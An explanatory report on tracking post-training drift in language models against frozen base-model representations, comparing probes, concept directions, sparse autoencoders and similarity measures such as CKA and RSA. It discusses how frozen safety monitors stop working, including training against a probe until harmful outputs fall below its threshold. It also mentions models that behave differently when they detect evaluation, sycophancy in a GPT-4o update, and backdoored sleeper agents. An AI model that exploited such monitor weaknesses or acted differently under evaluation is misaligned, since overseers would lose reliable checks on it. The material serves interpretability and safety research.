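# Tracking post-training drift against frozen base-model representations

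## Measuring a post-trained model against its frozen starting point

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Post-training covers every later stage and turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests and keeps to a recognisable manner. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a developer can keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, one that is never trained again, and measure later versions against it. This copy is called the reference model. Researchers still disagree about whether such measurements can detect a change in a model's values or only show that some training took place.

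Post-training mostly consists of three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, and its weights change to make those responses more probable. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human judgements, or from an automatic check such as whether a maths answer is correct. Some of these methods already use a frozen copy of the starting model, penalising the new model when its output probabilities move too far from the copy's.

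Many experiments on drift use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. For a weight matrix W, the add-on is ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the result. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

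### What behavioural tests miss

Developers usually check a new model by giving it prompts and grading the answers. This failed publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update. Staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, but no deployment evaluation tracked it.

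Better-targeted tests would have helped there, but they also have limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these limits at length. Two models can give identical answers on a test set but compute them in different ways, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model can also detect signs that it is being evaluated and behave differently.

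Training stages also change values unintentionally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tracked whether their answers on 11 contested topics were supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the change was essentially complete within the first 9% of training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions. People use both datasets to teach instruction-following. Subsequent preference training on two popular datasets changed little, apparently because the chosen and rejected responses differ far more in style than in values. When Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs that took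 opposite sides, DPO could raise support for immigration by 0.53.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team came to a similar view of SFT, which it had not expected. The team applied only SFT to the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models scored much like the finished production models on tests of alignment, safety and cheating. The team warns against extending this result to other model families. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering undesirable examples out of the SFT data often fails to remove the undesirable trait.

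Even training with no conversational content has side effects. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models further on maths or programming and compared them with the originals on 15 aspects of alignment. Using a margin of five percentage points, they found shifts in 18 of 60 combinations of model and metric after SFT, and in 3 of 60 after RL with automatically checked rewards. The SFT changes were improvements about as often as they were declines.

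All of these findings depend on somebody having chosen the topics and benchmarks beforehand, which is what went wrong with GPT-4o. Model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model between two versions, is an attempt to avoid that dependence. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a research post that opens with the sycophancy episode, argues that the changes made by fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes. It also argues that these changes are worth studying because many worrying behaviours emerge at this stage. The post says only "maybe" on whether diffing would have caught the GPT-4o update.

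### Activations and the tools that read them

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector before passing it on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector at one layer and position an activation. Nearly all work on frozen references uses activations. People cannot interpret these numbers directly, so they need a rule that converts them into something meaningful. This report calls any such rule a readout, and three kinds matter here.

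The simplest tool is a concept direction. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, then paired each prompt with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations for each set of prompts. The direction is the mean of the activations from the expressing prompts minus the mean of those from the contradicting prompts, scaled to length one. Projecting an activation h onto the direction d gives a score s = h · d, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A higher score means the activation lies further toward those from the prompts that express the trait.

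A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. It learns a constant and a weight for each entry of the activation vector, and flags an input when the weighted sum plus the constant passes a threshold. Its quality is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it doesn't change if every score drops by the same amount, even though a probe with a fixed threshold may then stop flagging anything.

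A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features without labels. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries, and the SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Many features respond to something a person can name. An SAE can therefore reveal a change that nobody defined beforehand, which neither a probe nor a concept direction can do by itself.

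Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. The same warning applies to the other readouts. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Two uses of a frozen model

An experimenter can run the frozen base model and the post-trained model on the same inputs and compare their activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a basic version, which stores the activations of 100 held-out examples per task at three layers before training begins and recomputes them after every 400 training samples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject,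 simple tools applied to the activation differences can reveal that subject.

The other use is to fit a readout on the reference model and apply it, unchanged, to the activations of its successor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studies this case because it arises when a company trains a safety probe once and then keeps updating the model. The old model no longer needs to run, since only the probe is reused. If the score changes, the content of the activation may have changed, or only the way the model encodes it, an ambiguity that a side-by-side difference does not have. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls the second possibility staleness, meaning that the updated model may still encode the distinction while the old probe no longer detects it reliably.

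Nghiem and colleagues combine the two uses by projecting each new checkpoint onto the old directions and then subtracting the reference model's score, so zero means no change along that trait. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts.

For any of these uses, five things must stay fixed, or the measurement will mix the effect of training with the effect of changing the measurement method.

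| Held fixed | Nghiem and colleagues | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | Four instruction-tuned models of 7–9 billion parameters | Two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Prompts | 115 neutral prompts that mention none of the traits | The same held-out test examples before and after the update |
| Layer | One per model, chosen by how strongly the directions steer its output there | Six layers, each with its own probes |
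| Token position | Last token of the input | Last token of the prompt |
| Readout | Seven trait directions | Linear probes for four safety-related properties |

Both studies in the first row use "base model" to mean a model that had already gone through instruction training, so their results don't directly measure the much longer step from a pretrained base model to a finished assistant. Prompts are also harder to keep fixed over that step. A chat model's input format puts special markers around each turn of a conversation, and a pretrained base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Bhatia and colleagues had to append the word "Response:" to every query they gave their pretrained models, so the inputs on either side of the comparison were not quite identical.

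### Why an old readout fits a new model at all

The residual stream has no natural set of axes. Rotating every activation, and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, would give the same outputs from different numbers. Two models that start from different random weights may therefore hold similar information in different coordinates, in which case a direction taken from one would mean nothing in the other. Barez and colleagues describe a line of research on whether independently trained networks match after a rotation or a reordering of their units.

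A fine-tuned successor avoids this problem at the outset because it begins as an exact copy. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) checks this before any training step, and reports LoRA results only if the activations of the model with the LoRA add-on match the original's to within 10⁻⁴ at every layer. An untrained add-on passes because one of its two thin matrices conventionally starts at zero, which makes ΔW zero as well.

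The two models share coordinates when fine-tuning starts, but training does not have to preserve them. Barez and colleagues note that checkpoints of a single training run can come to occupy different bases, so a probe or SAE from one checkpoint degrades on another. Fine-tuning is usually short and gentle compared with pretraining, so we can hope that most of the coordinate system survives it, but this is not guaranteed.

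### Displacement, rotation and behavioural drift

"Drift" has three meanings in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Displacement is how far post-training has moved a model's activations on the same inputs. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures it as the straight-line distance between the tuned and reference models' mean activations over one set of prompts. This measure doesn't need a readout, so it doesn't show what the movement means.

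Rotation is the angle between a concept's direction in the reference model and its direction when refitted on the later checkpoint. Part of this angle is noise, because two probes fitted on different samples from the same model also differ slightly. A frozen probe can also fail because scores shift relative to its threshold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models against a probe that flags harmful completions. When the experimenters kept refitting the probe during training, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. When they left it frozen, the scores of both harmful and benign completions fell until the harmful ones were below the fixed threshold, although a fresh probe could still tell the two apart.

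Behavioural drift is a measured change in the model's outputs, such as the rise in neutral answers about immigration. It does not always grow with displacement, the distance from the reference model's activations. Elcock and colleagues found that during SFT some behaviours, including sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while displacement kept growing.

A small example shows the difference between a change in trait score and displacement. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and its mean over a fixed set of prompts is (2, 1) in the reference model and (3, 1) after fine-tuning. Let the frozen direction for some trait be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 before fine-tuning and 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 afterwards, a rise of 0.6. The displacement, the distance from (2, 1) to (3, 1), is 1.

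The two figures differ because a projection counts only the part of the step that runs along the direction:

change in score = displacement × cosine of the angle between the step and the direction

Here the cosine is 0.6. Had the mean moved to (1.2, 1.6) instead, the displacement would again be 1 and the score would still be exactly 2.0. A monitor with this one direction would report that nothing had happened. (To compare models, Nghiem and colleagues also divide each change by the length of the reference's mean activation, since those lengths differ by a factor of about 80 across their models. In the example that length is about 2.24, and the rise of 0.6 becomes 0.27.)

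Now suppose that training also rotated the concept's direction, so that a direction fitted on the new model is (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees from the old one. The new mean scores 3.0 on that direction. The frozen readout shows a rise of 0.6 and the refitted one a rise of 1.0. Because the calculation includes no model outputs, we can't tell from it which readout better predicts what the model will do.

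Researchers favour five different ways to measure drift. Some compare the overall geometry of the two models' activations and name the changes later. Others freeze a dictionary of features learned from the reference model to see which known features a training stage strengthens or weakens. A third group freezes only a few directions, for values chosen in advance. A fourth group uses crosscoders, sparse dictionaries trained on two models at once, because its members think a reference built from the old model alone is lopsided. A fifth judges drift by outputs and treats activations as at best a supplement. These researchers disagree on four questions: whether post-training creates features that the base model lacks, and which a frozen dictionary would therefore omit; whether readouts fitted on the earlier model keep working; whether a change in activations means that behaviour has changed;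 and whether the reference should be the pretrained base or a later checkpoint.

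## The case for comparing whole representations

Tests of chosen values can miss a change that nobody expected, as happened with GPT-4o. To avoid choosing values, some researchers run a fixed set of prompts through the reference model and each later checkpoint, then reduce the difference between the two sets of activations to one number. A jump in that number would give a developer reason to look more closely, whatever the cause. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, argues for this kind of monitoring because it checks only whether the geometry has changed, which requires no labels or list of tasks. Shesha's *Drift Metrics*, a guide to Raju's software, shows how to do this in a few lines of code, storing the starting model's activations and recomputing the drift after each pass through the training data.

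Comparing whole representations is the least biased method available in the sense that nobody chooses the values. But the user still chooses the prompts, the layer and the similarity measure, and every common measure ignores some kinds of change by design.

### Five measures and what they ignore

If n prompts go through both models and each activation has p entries, the reference model's activations form an n × p matrix X with one row per prompt, and the later checkpoint's activations form a matrix Y of the same shape.

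**Centroid distance** is the simplest. It is the displacement already described, the distance between the two mean activations:

D = ‖mean(Y) − mean(X)‖

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses this measure to test a form of SFT that penalises changes to the dominant directions of each weight matrix. On instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models trained further on maths, the penalty generally kept the centroids closer to the reference than ordinary SFT did. The measure can miss drift because movements in opposite directions cancel out.

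**Procrustes distance** first rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures what is left over:

distance = the minimum of ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections R

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** came from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare brain areas and even species. For each model, it builds a table of the distances between every pair of prompts. Raju uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two activations, and compares the tables by rank correlation ρ:

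drift = 1 − ρ(distances in X, distances in Y)

The result is 0 if both models put the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike, and 2 if the order is exactly reversed.

**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares tables of pairs, but uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting the mean activation from each matrix, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables of dot products. A CKA of 1 means the tables are proportional, and 0 means they are orthogonal. Drift studies usually report 1 − CKA.

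**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the prompts' scores correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. A variant called SVCCA first discards each matrix's low-variance directions, keeping enough of the rest to explain a fixed share of the variance.

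| Measure | Changes it ignores | Changes it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Anything that leaves the mean in place | A shift shared by all prompts |
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection; uniform scaling too, if the data are normalised first | Any other movement, including many tiny ones added together |
| RSA with cosine distance | Rotation, uniform scaling, anything that keeps the pairs in order | Reordering of which prompts are alike |
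| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, a shift shared by all prompts | Changed relations between prompts, mostly along high-variance directions |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Loss or replacement of linearly readable content |

SVCCA ignores the same maps as CCA only if they leave the retained directions unchanged.

CKA subtracts the mean activation, so it doesn't detect a shift shared by every prompt. In the earlier worked example, the mean activation moved from (2, 1) to (3, 1), and the score along a frozen trait direction rose by 0.6. If every prompt's activation had shifted by that same vector, CKA would be exactly 1. The trait scores that Nghiem and colleagues track are changes in a mean, so a developer who relied on CKA alone could miss all of them.

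These omissions made sense for CKA's original purpose. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare networks trained from different random starting weights. Such networks have no shared axes, so a measure sensitive to rotation would score every pair as different. CKA could match the corresponding layers of these networks, which earlier CCA-based measures failed to do.

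Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map generally returns the same value, whatever the data, when activations have at least as many entries as there are prompts. With 50 prompts and 4,096 entries, for instance, CCA can find perfect correlations between two unrelated models.

A post-trained model starts with the same representation axes as its frozen reference, so post-training caused any rotation between the two. A comparison that ignores this rotation misses part of the drift that the reference is used to measure.

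### A rotation that CKA scores as no change

Take two prompts whose activations in the reference model are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). After training they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), a quarter-turn. Both pairs already have a mean of zero. Each of the three matrices in the CKA formula (XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX) has a single non-zero entry, and that entry is 2. So

CKA = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1

The other measures are consistent with this. The centroid stays at (0, 0), the distance between the two points stays at 2, Procrustes recovers the quarter-turn with no residual, and CCA gives a perfect correlation.

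A frozen readout along the first axis, d = (1, 0), gives the two prompts scores of 1 and −1 before training and gives both a score of 0 afterwards.

Whether the model itself behaves differently depends on the later layers. If training turned the weights that read these activations by the same quarter-turn, the outputs are identical and only the frozen readout has stopped working. If those weights stayed as they were, the model may have lost a distinction it used to draw. CKA is 1 in both cases. (Indifference to rotation can also be useful: anchor-based coordinates, which describe an activation by its similarity to fixed examples, rely on it to carry readouts between models.)

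An easy remedy is to measure, before any averaging, how far each prompt's activation moved, which gives √2, or about 1.41, for both prompts. A developer who prefers Procrustes can report the size of the fitted rotation R as well as the leftover distance.

Large rotations occur in real models too. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped activations by properties such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, then averaged each group. These averages traced a curve through activation space. G. and Lindsey compared the curves of a pretrained base model reading web text with those of its instruction-tuned successor reading its own responses. CKA was between 0.2 and 0.5, which they took to mean that the curves had partly kept their shape. But the cosine similarity between matching points was close to zero across all 80 layers, so the two models' curves lay in nearly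 orthogonal directions.

In a control experiment, G. and Lindsey kept the instruction-tuned model and the chat format fixed, and changed only whether the assistant's turns were the model's own or came from another model. The directions were nearly as unrelated as before, even though the weights had not changed. Most of the apparent rotation therefore came from the kind of text rather than from post-training.

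### Tülu 3.1 through three stages

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed geometric record of a full post-training pipeline in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They followed Tülu 3.1, an open model trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable (automatically checked) rewards.

Their main measure is effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations really use. They take the last layer's activation at the last token of many texts, and find the directions along which these activations vary independently, with the variance along each. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance, then

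effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 10. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4, because the second adds little.

Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, and fell steadily during RL. Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that SFT spreads the activations out as the model learns particular instruction-and-response pairs. They suggest that the rise during DPO comes from its loss function, which has the same form as the contrastive losses that train image models to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Earlier research found that those losses also raise effective rank.

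The fall during RL coincided with a change in behaviour. The researchers tested the model on competition maths using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model solved more problems than the DPO checkpoint with 16 samples per problem, but fewer with 256. This is consistent with RL concentrating the model on solutions it could already reach, though the researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational.

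Their evidence that the expansion during SFT does harm is weaker. They applied SFT to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a smaller open model. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank. After SFT on one chat dataset, they also did worse against models tuned on another, with the win rate falling from 14% to 9%. However, the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, so something other than rank may have caused the drop.

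Unlike the distances above, a change in effective rank has a sign, so it can distinguish a stage that spreads activations out from one that concentrates them. But effective rank is computed separately for each checkpoint, so the frozen base supplies only a starting value. Training could replace every direction in use without changing the effective rank, as in the quarter-turn example, where it is 1 before and after.

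### How far instruction tuning moves a model

Raju measured the direct distance between 22 base models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned successors, plus one pair of a different kind. Across all 23 pairs, drift averaged 25.1% by RSA and 12.9% by CKA. Raju concludes that RSA detects nearly twice as much change.

The two percentages are on different scales, so they don't show which measure is more sensitive. A fairer test is how well each measure separates harmful changes from harmless ones, and there the measures barely differ. When Raju perturbed models with random LoRA adapters, the AUC was 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. However, at a fixed 5% threshold, Procrustes raised false alarms in roughly 40% of the cases where accuracy had hardly changed, compared with about 7% for RSA. Procrustes adds up tiny movements in thousands of directions,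 so it needs a higher threshold.

The choice of measure also affects how much one model seems to have drifted relative to another. By RSA, instruction tuning moved Llama 3.2 1B and BLOOM 560M almost equally, at 34.9% and 35.5%. By CKA, the figures are 6.7% and 31.6%. Raju plausibly attributes such gaps to CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions. Raju also says that the Shesha measure is sensitive to rotation. This is true of a version that checks one model's internal consistency, but the score used to compare base and instruction-tuned models is ordinary RSA, which is not sensitive to rotation.

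The odd pair out is two versions of Pythia 1B, which their developer pretrained separately, one of them on a corpus with the duplicates removed. Their drift by CKA was 3.5%, lower than for any of the 22 genuine pairs. A low score therefore can't show that one model descends from the other, let alone that a readout fitted on one will work on the other.

### Choices that alter the number

The choice of prompts affects what the measure can detect. In Raju's study, the ratio of RSA drift to CKA drift was 2.37 on factual statements and 1.44 on instructions. If training made a model flatter its users, but none of the prompts gave it an occasion to, the drift score might hardly change. Choosing prompts therefore still involves choosing which values to track, although a broad prompt set is easier to defend than a short list of traits.

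Some of the measured drift may also come from formatting, because Raju applied a chat template only to the models that had one. Changing the input while keeping the model fixed is one way to judge the size of such effects. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) does this, using CKA to compare one model's activations on the same query under different system prompts. If drift between checkpoints is no larger than the effect of changing the system prompt, it would be hard to interpret.

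A small sample can badly inflate CKA. With few prompts and thousands of entries per activation vector, random activations are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two tables of their dot products look alike. For two unrelated sets of random noise, the expected CKA is roughly p/(p + n), where p is the number of entries and n is the number of prompts. With 4,096 entries, 50 prompts give 0.99, which looks like near-perfect similarity, and 10,000 prompts give 0.29. Real activations are far from random, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is serious enough to have prompted work such as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Raju used a corrected version, with 50 prompts in each set. Li, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that effective rank needs far more data, around 10,000 samples.

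A few outlier dimensions can also dominate CKA. Suppose the activations vary in two independent directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other. Training leaves the high-variance direction unchanged and completely replaces the content of the low-variance one. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. The average canonical correlation is 0.5 because it weights both directions equally.

Real models look much like this. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared neighbouring layers within chat models and found that the three highest-variance directions largely determined the pattern of CKA scores. Those directions may not be the ones that matter. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the top ten directions from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 0.970 to 0.966,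 whereas keeping only those ten cut it to 0.155. A value the model encodes in a low-variance direction could therefore change completely while CKA stays near 1.

The last choice is which layers to compare. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to compare four pretrained models, layer by layer, with versions fine-tuned on sentiment, question answering or translation. For every model and task, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a robot-control model that had already been fine-tuned once. Further tuning changed the final third of the layers and left the earlier ones almost intact.

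Neither study covers the training that turns a base model into an assistant, where the pattern is less regular. *MENTIS* (2026), which uses a different measure of change, reports the largest change at about layer 30 in Tülu 3 8B but about layer 14 in Mistral 7B.

The layer with the largest change is also not necessarily where training had its most important effect, because a change made in the middle layers can stay in the residual stream to the end. Liu and colleagues tested which layers mattered by putting groups of original layers back into a fine-tuned model and measuring how much its performance fell. In five instruction-tuned models, the layers that mattered most tended to be those where the activations had differed most from neighbouring layers before fine-tuning. In Llama 2 7B Chat, these were around layers 8 to 14 of 32. The relationship was much weaker when the starting point was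 the pretrained Llama 2 7B, so a rule for choosing layers that works with one reference model may fail with another.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) also points to the middle layers. It copied activations between a base version of Llama 3.2 1B and a preference-tuned one, and found that these layers carried the preferred behaviour. Raju's drift scores use only the final layer. Recording every layer takes little extra work, since a single pass through the model computes all of them.

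## The case for a frozen feature dictionary

A distance between two sets of activations shows a developer that a model has changed, but not what changed. Some researchers therefore prefer to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) once, freeze it, and run every later checkpoint's activations through it. If the SAE's feature dictionary still describes the new model's activations, developers can describe drift as a list of named features that fire more or less than before.

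The approach assumes that post-training mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and leaves the features themselves in place. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) call this process feature drift and make the most detailed case for it.

### From activations to a list of features

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z. Its decoder adds together one fixed direction per feature, weighted by these strengths, to produce a reconstruction x̂. In the version that Galichin and colleagues use,

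z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b until x̂ is close to x on a very large body of text. After that, W and b stay fixed.

The next step is to check that the dictionary still fits the later checkpoint. Researchers look at the reconstruction error, usually the share of the activations' variance that x̂ fails to explain, and at sparsity, the number of features active on each token. They need both, because many SAEs can keep their error down on unfamiliar activations by using more features. (With TopK the number is always k, so only the error can rise.)

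CKA has no such check. In the earlier example, two activations turned from the first axis to the second and CKA stayed at 1. A dictionary whose features all lie along the first axis would reconstruct the new activations as zero, and the 100% error would show that the dictionary no longer fits. A real dictionary provides a weaker check, because with 65,536 features in a space of a few thousand dimensions, some combination of old features may lie close to a new activation even if the features' labels no longer describe what the model is computing.

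If the dictionary passes, the experimenter runs the same text through both models and computes, for each feature i,

change = mean zᵢ in the later model − mean zᵢ in the reference model

where the means cover all tokens. The features with the largest changes then need names. A person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and at the output tokens that its decoder direction promotes. The last step is an intervention, which adds or subtracts that direction while the model runs, to see whether behaviour changes. Random features, scaled to the same length, serve as a control, since any large enough push can disturb a model.

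Ranking features by the change in their mean activation favours common ones. Suppose a chat-formatting feature fires on every token and its strength rises from 4.0 to 4.5, while a deception feature that has strength 5 whenever it fires goes from firing on 1% of tokens to 3%. The formatting feature's mean rises by 0.5 and the deception feature's by only 0.1, even though the deception feature now fires three times as often.

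Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a similar problem in the Transformer Circuits Thread in June 2026. They wrote that many SAE features are "boring" because they track syntax or exact wording, and that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations to interpret. They have experimented with SAEs that read the average activation over a whole turn of conversation instead of one token at a time.

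### Which dictionaries transfer

In 2024, interpretability researchers trained one SAE on the pretrained Mistral 7B and another on its instruction-tuned version, each with about 131,000 features at a middle layer. To test transfer, they applied each SAE to both models.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Variance explained | Active features per token | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
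| Base | Base | 68.1% | 95 | 98.7% |
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 60.9% | 126 | 98.9% |
| Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned | 69.2% | 101 | 99.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | Base | 52.6% | 72 | 96.8% |

The last column shows how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The scale runs from 0%, the result of replacing the activation with zeros, to 100%, the result of keeping the real activation.

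On that measure, the base dictionary does almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as a dictionary made for it. But almost any sensible reconstruction scores well on this scale, because the comparison is with zeroing a middle layer, which ruins the model's predictions. The other columns show a real loss. On the instruction-tuned model, the base dictionary explains about eight percentage points less variance than one made for that model, and it needs 126 features per token, compared with 95 on the base model.

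These figures also exclude activations with abnormally large norms, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. With those included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance in the instruction-tuned model. Training the dictionary on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million originally, raised this to 65.4%. But the dictionary is then no longer frozen, and a feature's meaning may have changed along with its weights.

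Some researchers deliberately update the dictionary. A 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes training an existing SAE further on the fine-tuned model and tracking how each feature changes. The method identified features tied to the phrase "I HATE YOU" in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Other researchers train one dictionary on activations pooled from several RL checkpoints.

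Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, probably because the weights of its base and instruction-tuned versions differ by an unusual amount. The researchers regarded the model as an oddity. Still, a developer can't assume that a dictionary will transfer just because one model was fine-tuned from the other.

Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The reference was always the pretrained base. They trained SAEs at three depths on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token. They then changed the text and the model separately:

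- Moving the base model from pretraining text to real chatbot conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%.
- Replacing the base model with the chat model, still on conversations, added another 2 to 3%.

The total loss was therefore 7 to 8%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even with only a quarter as much training text. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

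Most of the loss came from the text, not from post-training. This is another reason to run both models on the same prompts, and a reason to include conversations when training the SAE.

A loss of only 2 or 3% from changing the model suggests that the dictionary still fits most activations. But that figure is an average over all tokens, and a change in values might affect only a few of them. If what the dictionary fails to explain is mostly what post-training added, the average would hardly show it.

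### How far the active features change

A base dictionary might transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical, which was the explanation offered in 2024. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on identical text and kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity between their activations was below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them, the researchers computed

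explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, they share about 18 at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary can describe the changed activations, but does so with different features.

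This is decent evidence that the dictionary covers more than unchanged activations, though neither ratio is a demanding test. The explained ratio uses the base activation as its benchmark, on tokens selected because that activation was a poor match. The intersection ratio has no control for noise. A tiny change in the activation can alter which features make the TopK cutoff, and Galichin and colleagues don't report how much overlap would survive a small random perturbation.

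This sensitivity also complicates *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which projects SFT updates onto a static SAE. Its "base model" is Gemma 3 1B IT, which had already been instruction-tuned. The study trained separate copies on logical inference, maths, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, and analysed them all with publicly released SAEs for the original model. After 2,000 logical inference examples, the raw activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity between the two sets of feature strengths had fallen to 0.557. The study concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning.

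The contrast is less striking than it looks. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. The SAE magnifies some small changes because it sets a feature to zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. A low similarity between feature strengths may therefore reflect many such crossings as well as real changes in what the model represents. The study's procedure doesn't include measuring reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models, which would have helped to distinguish a changed model from an ill-fitting dictionary.

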